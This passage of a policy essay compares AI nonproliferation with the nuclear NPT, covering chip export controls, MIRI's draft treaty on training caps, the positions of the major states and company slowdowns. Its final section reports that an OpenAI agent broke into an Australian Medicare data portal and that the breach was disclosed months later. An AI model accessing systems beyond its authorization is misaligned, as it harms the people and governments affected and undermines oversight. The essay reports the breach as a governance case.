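The secrecy gives the small state nine months of safety and the United States seven, so both are right to want it. The small state is still much worse off at the end. The United States, like the hostile power, can read the small state's messages, and it could choose to use the weakness at any time from month 0 until the small state had finished in month 39.

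An earlier warning would help the small state more than publication would. If it had heard in month 0, it would have finished three months sooner without anyone revealing the method. The American government might answer that each additional government it tells could leak the information, and that a leak would hurt slow states most.

The companies publish some findings of this kind. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described attacks on a proposed signature scheme and on a weakened version of a common cipher. Neither attack affected systems in use. Danger therefore seems to explain the secrecy in December better than a general wish to keep knowledge in American hands. But for now the most dangerous findings go to Washington first because the companies that make them are American. The joint statement points out that American laboratories are not the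 only ones, and a Chinese laboratory would presumably tell Beijing first.

### What other governments object to

Governments outside the leading AI states complain mostly about access and having no say. Khan (2026), in *AI investment divergence posing challenges for least developed nations*, reports that ministers at a congress in September called for joint action to prevent the "colonisation" of advanced technology. Later that month, developing countries at the United Nations asked for a bigger part in writing the rules, according to Dunya News' *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance* (2026). The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, argued in Shanghai in July that all of humanity, not a handful of powers, should shape AI (Global Issues, *Guterres*, 2026).

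Chen (2026), in *China AI summit hears Global South needs equal access*, reports that delegates at the Shanghai conference also warned that splitting the world into technological blocs would isolate emerging markets and concentrate computing in rich countries. China hosted the conference and is the main target of the American chip rules, so it had good reason to publicize this complaint. It made a similar argument about nuclear weapons in the 1960s, long before it joined the NPT.

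The countries that the November rule named reacted much more mildly. Singapore defended its reputation as a trusted business hub and did not condemn the rule. Ang quotes a Thai vice-minister, Kirida Bhaopichitr, as saying that Thailand did not want to be a transit point for chips on their way to China and would look more closely at data centres. Indonesia asked its companies what the rule would cost them. Malaysia was already checking whether chips had left the country. These governments may accept the American aim, but they also want American chips and investment, and as South Korea found in 1976, it is hard to argue with the supplier of something you need.

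These requests are for more access, whereas Ireland campaigned for a ban on spreading nuclear weapons because it thought that more of them would make the world more dangerous for everyone. Most governments want AI for their hospitals, schools and companies, and few small states seem worried about a neighbour's language model. The usual defence of the NPT, that it also binds a state's neighbours, is therefore much weaker for AI. Malaysia, for example, gives up some chips and gains little from Thailand having to do the same.

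A small state might gain protection from criminals. NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn* reports that the intelligence agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand warned in June 2026 that serious AI-assisted attacks were only months away. A rich country can hire people to repair its networks and can probably get access to Mythos to help them. A poor one with old software and few specialists can do little except hope that the attackers are badly equipped. It therefore gains more than the United States does from each month in which the best attack tools stay scarce, just as a country without missile defences gains more than one with them if its neighbour has no missiles.

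That is a strong reply to the charge that such limits serve only the powerful, and it applies well to ransomware gangs but less well to governments. A limit that leaves the tools with the United States and China does not help a small state whose main worry is American or Chinese spying. The scarcity also will not last if open-weight models are only some months behind, so what the poor country does with those months matters a great deal. Giving its security teams early access to the defensive tools would help it more than an extra month of scarcity, and the leading states would lose only some of the vulnerabilities they now use to spy.

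## Agreements that would bind the leading AI states themselves

The NPT placed few limits on its nuclear-weapon states, which kept their arsenals and promised only to negotiate about disarmament. Chip controls and selective release also limit the spread of advanced AI but leave American companies free to build stronger models. A limit on development would restrict what those companies build. If great powers favour nonproliferation because it restricts other states and not themselves, they should favour a limit on development much less.

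### A ceiling on training

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, think that superintelligence built with present methods would probably kill everyone. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), written by MIRI staff, is one of the most detailed proposals for limiting AI development. It contains a fifteen-article draft treaty, partly modelled on the NPT, that the United States and China would lead and other states would join.

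The draft would bar anyone from using more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations to train a new model, or more than 10²³ to train an existing one further. Between 10²² and 10²⁴, a developer would need permission. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about three times as many operations as the draft would allow, and MIRI's *Summary* (2026) puts GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, at more than ten times the limit. Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training, so they limited operations instead.

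Inspectors can enforce the cap because training takes many specialised chips. Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep their chips in a declared, monitored facility. Sixteen H100s need about a week to perform 10²² operations, so a cheat with the largest unmonitored cluster would need about 100 weeks to reach the 10²⁴ limit.

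Better training methods could undermine the cap. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, three years from now a training run at the legal limit could achieve what takes 27 times as many operations today. The draft therefore also bans research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. People could keep using existing models, and specialised systems such as medical software could get exemptions.

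### American and Chinese inspectors

A council would govern the agreement, with the United States and China as its first and perhaps only members. It would act by consensus, and either member could veto decisions of the technical body that does the daily work.

| | NPT | Draft agreement |
|---|---|---|
| What the leaders keep | Their arsenals | Their existing models, and their chips under monitoring |
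| Who must accept inspection | Non-nuclear-weapon states | Every member |
| Who can block an amendment | Any of the five nuclear-weapon states, any other member on the IAEA's board, or half of all members | The United States or China |
| Conditions for leaving | Three months' notice | Twelve months' notice, and giving up or disabling large chip clusters |
| Force against violators | No provision | Sabotage or military action as a last resort |

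A Brazilian university that wanted to train a model with 10²³ operations would need written approval from an American inspector and a Chinese inspector, both present in the building, and either could refuse. An American company would need the same two approvals. The technical body would pass everything it learned to Washington and Beijing, but Brazil would have no right to see all of it.

States that stayed out of the agreement could not buy AI chips from members and might face sanctions or visa bans. Given credible evidence that a state was trying to build superintelligence, any member could sabotage the project, seize the chips or bomb the data centre, normally after trying milder measures. The other members would promise not to treat a justified attack as aggression. Scher and colleagues cite the June 2025 air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites as a precedent.

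They include force because they think a pause by only some countries would soon fail. They estimate that a Chinese company would catch up about six months after the United States stopped alone, and that if both countries stopped, someone else would probably catch up within a couple of years.

### Does the cap help or hurt the leaders?

The United States would lose a great deal of freedom to act. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, cite a United Nations panel's finding that the country has roughly 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, compared with 15% for China. Under the cap, that advantage would no longer produce a better model. Scher and colleagues list the loss of America's technological lead among the drawbacks of their plan. Washington would also have to let Chinese officials into American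 data centres and give them a veto over training there, whereas the NPT required nothing comparable of its nuclear-weapon states.

Brazil might see the same treaty as a way to make the present ranking permanent. American and Chinese companies could go on using models that took far more than 10²⁴ operations to train, while Brazil could never legally train one like them. Brazil could still get capable AI by downloading existing open-weight models, but the leaders would keep most of the world's chips and so could run many more copies of a model at once.

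Great powers have limited themselves before and kept their rank. In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which Scher and colleagues also cite, the United States, Britain and Japan agreed to scrap warships. The treaty allowed Japan three tons of battleship for every five it allowed the United States or Britain. Japan came to resent the ratio and left the treaty in the 1930s. A cap on AI might be hard to sustain for the same reason, especially if countries outside the council came to doubt that superintelligence was dangerous.

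The draft's rules on force would also favour powerful members in practice. Any member could in theory act against any violator, but Brazil, for example, could not realistically attack a data centre in Texas. If a member complained that an American strike had been unnecessary, the United States could apparently block a finding against it, because the council decides by consensus.

Scher and colleagues anticipate some of this. Their draft forbids using an attack to take territory or change a government, requires the attacker to explain itself publicly and allows the council to admit more members. They also argue that the present race concentrates power more than their treaty would, because a handful of people at one company might control a superintelligence. That is a strong reply if superintelligence is possible fairly soon, because a frozen lead of some months is a modest privilege compared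 with winning the race outright, as the United States or China might.

The leading states would therefore do better under the cap than under a treaty that Brazil might write, but probably not better than under no treaty. A different design could narrow the gap between them and other states. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI, proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040 while spreading power across more companies and countries, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

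### A test of what leaders want

If the leading AI states want limits mainly to protect their freedom of action, they should favour limits on other states and resist limits on themselves. If they mainly fear a catastrophe, they should accept both, provided they can check that their rivals comply.

A government that doubts the danger would also resist limits on itself. Suppose, with invented figures, that every country would lose 100 in a catastrophe. A leading state expects to gain 15 from continuing the race, and a state without frontier AI expects to gain 3 from the products. The leader should prefer a cap if it thinks the chance of catastrophe is above 15%, and the other state should prefer one if it thinks the chance is above 3%. If the chance were 10%, a figure that Scher and colleagues use, and both states knew it, they would still disagree about a cap. But a leader that put the chance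 at 1% would also refuse a cap, even if it expected to gain only 2 from continuing the race.

A leading AI state's refusal to cap its own training fits the great-power argument but doesn't prove it. A serious offer to accept a cap would count against the argument, and would be stronger evidence than a refusal. If a state with no frontier AI supports a cap, that is weak evidence of fear, because the state would give up little.

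### The American position

The United States has acted roughly as the great-power argument predicts, restricting chip sales abroad while opposing international rules for its own developers. It objected when the United Nations launched its Global Dialogue on AI Governance in September 2025 (CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*). In February 2026 the White House adviser Michael Kratsios told a summit in New Delhi, "We totally reject global governance of AI" (SpaceDaily's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026)). President Trump told the General Assembly in September that the United States would encourage AI, "not rein it in" (Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026)).

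At home, an executive order of June 2026 lets developers voluntarily give the government up to 30 days' access to a model before release. Tanner and colleagues note that it expressly rules out compulsory licensing of development. But ten days later the Commerce Department imposed its brief licence requirement on foreigners' use of Anthropic's newest models.

The Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic also shows how much the government values its freedom of action. *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use its model Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one on 25 September 2026, although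 a court in California had ruled in August that a parallel designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. In June President Trump had ordered agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit how the government uses their products.

A government that won't accept limits from its own supplier seems unlikely to welcome them from a council that includes China. But officials may object to a private company setting military policy and still be willing to negotiate limits with another government, as American presidents did with nuclear weapons. The dispute was also about how the military uses a model, not how powerful a model anyone may train.

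Washington has not rejected all cooperation either. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) reports a narrow deal with China on AI incidents, and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), by Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, mentions a hotline for reporting them. Amodei also writes that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence advocated steps similar to Anthropic's use of outside evaluators. These measures barely restrict what the United States can do, so they fit the great-power argument too.

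### China, India and Europe

China is harder to fit into the test because it leads most of the world in AI but trails the United States. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) reports that China does not oppose international oversight within the United Nations framework. At the first session of the UN dialogue, in Geneva in July 2026, China's representative spoke about narrowing the gap between countries with and without AI and called the UN the main channel for governance (People's Daily Online, *China calls for bridging AI divides at inaugural UN Global Dialogue*, 2026). China is also setting up its own World AI Cooperation Organization, and 29 countries have signed the founding agreement.

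China's campaign for wider access to AI suggests that it wants more than to keep AI from others, but the campaign also serves its own interests. China gains from access if other countries adopt Chinese models, and from oversight if that slows the United States. In September it agreed to a separate AI dialogue with Washington, which its foreign ministry called "an important pathway" (Global Times' *China always participates in global AI governance with constructive, responsible attitude* (2026)). China has not yet faced the strongest part of the test, because neither a dialogue nor general support for UN oversight amounts to accepting a cap on its own training.

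*What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) quotes India's foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, defending "the right of each nation to shape its ecosystem" with its own models. India refused the NPT partly because the treaty made an existing inequality permanent. It would object to a cap that left the biggest models in American and Chinese hands for much the same reason.

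European governments have gone furthest towards asking for limits on development. In September 2026 Finland and Norway called for testing before release, independent evaluation, common standards and a study of a possible international institution. Norway says 22 leaders backed the call. Like Ireland in 1958, the two countries give up little by proposing this, but their proposal would apply to the strongest developers and not just to countries trying to catch up. France is more divided. It used its presidency of the Security Council to hold the council's first meeting on the safety risks of frontier AI, but President Macron said France intends to take part in the race. The European Union has delayed the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems by 16 months.

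### Smaller states ask for more than safety

Most other governments mainly ask for access. In the more than 1,500 written submissions the UN collected before the Geneva session, governments were the only group to rank building countries' own capacity first, while most other groups ranked safety first.

At the United Nations in September, Türkiye called for a UN convention on AI, and Barbados wanted rules that every state had a chance to shape. Nigeria's vice-president refused to surrender his country's technological future "to paranoia", and Argentina's president opposed regulating AI in advance. Pakistan took the calls to slow frontier AI seriously, but its foreign minister warned that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping".

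In the example above, a state with little to gain from the race should want a cap even if it thinks the risk is fairly small, so Nigeria evidently either expects much larger benefits or doubts the risk. Pakistan has a different concern. It could accept a slower pace if the United States and China did not decide alone who gets access. The MIRI draft would do little to address that concern, because it promises members continued use of safe AI but lets two governments decide what counts as safe.

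These speeches also make it hard to claim that limits on AI mainly serve small states. Ireland could point to many non-nuclear states that wanted its resolution, but no comparable majority has yet asked for a ban on superintelligence.

### Restraint by companies

Some American companies have been more willing than their government to slow down. Their restraint is poor evidence of what the government wants, and it cannot bind a competitor in China.

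In September 2026, Amodei proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies admit outside evaluators, that democratic countries coordinate on the pace of development, and that they then seek an understanding with authoritarian ones. In November he announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his explanation that the company wanted to improve alignment and the security of the model's weights. No incident had prompted the delay. He called six weeks very substantial because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

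The AI Futures Project expects a much smaller effect. Eli Lifland, one of its forecasters, reports a median estimate that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by two to three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low (Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, so the company can presumably start the training run with better methods and recover most of the lost time. Lifland expects a larger effect from the company's experiment of waiting 14 days before using a new frontier model to research more capable ones. He estimates that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks if Anthropic kept it up as progress accelerated.

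The security work may still make the six weeks worthwhile. But better protection against theft limits spread, so part of what looks like restraint also protects the company's lead. Amodei openly wants both. He supports coordination with China and export controls against it, and he rejects a pause partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible to show China that the United States was serious, and resume only if negotiations failed.

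Companies that slow down together face a legal problem. AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026) reports that chatbot subscribers sued the four companies on 18 September. The subscribers allege that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting a slowdown. Public statements are weaker evidence of a conspiracy than a secret deal, but good intentions may not be much of a defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court refused to let an engineers' society justify a ban on competitive bidding by appealing to public safety.

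Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust exemption for safety talks, while Sam Altman of OpenAI said that safety work need not wait for one. Unless the government helps, a company can avoid antitrust risk only by slowing down alone, which gives its competitors a chance to overtake it. Only governments can compel every leading developer to adopt the "predictable, verifiable pacing" that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) the industry needed.

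### The breach of an Australian Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent, a model that carries out tasks on its own, broke into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reports that the government did not learn of this until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". He disclosed it on 23 September, the day the Security Council met to discuss frontier AI.

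Australia does not build frontier models, so the harm it suffered came from development in another country. Limits on spread would not have helped, because nobody had stolen the agent or bought it against American wishes. Keeping frontier AI from Australia's neighbours would not have helped either, so the usual defence of nonproliferation does not apply to a case like this.

A cap on training might have prevented the breach if it had taken effect before OpenAI trained the model. A rule about how companies test and supervise their agents would be a more direct remedy, along with a duty to tell an affected government within days instead of months. Finland and Norway's call for testing before release would partly provide this remedy, though it might miss agents that companies use only internally.

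Nuclear testing produced a similar problem. In 1954 fallout from an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific sickened the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, and one man died. Japan had no nuclear weapons, and a ban on their spread would not have protected its fishermen. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They accepted this limit partly because they could still test underground. Australia may have a better chance of getting safer testing of AI agents than a cap on training, because American companies could accept safer testing and still build stronger models.
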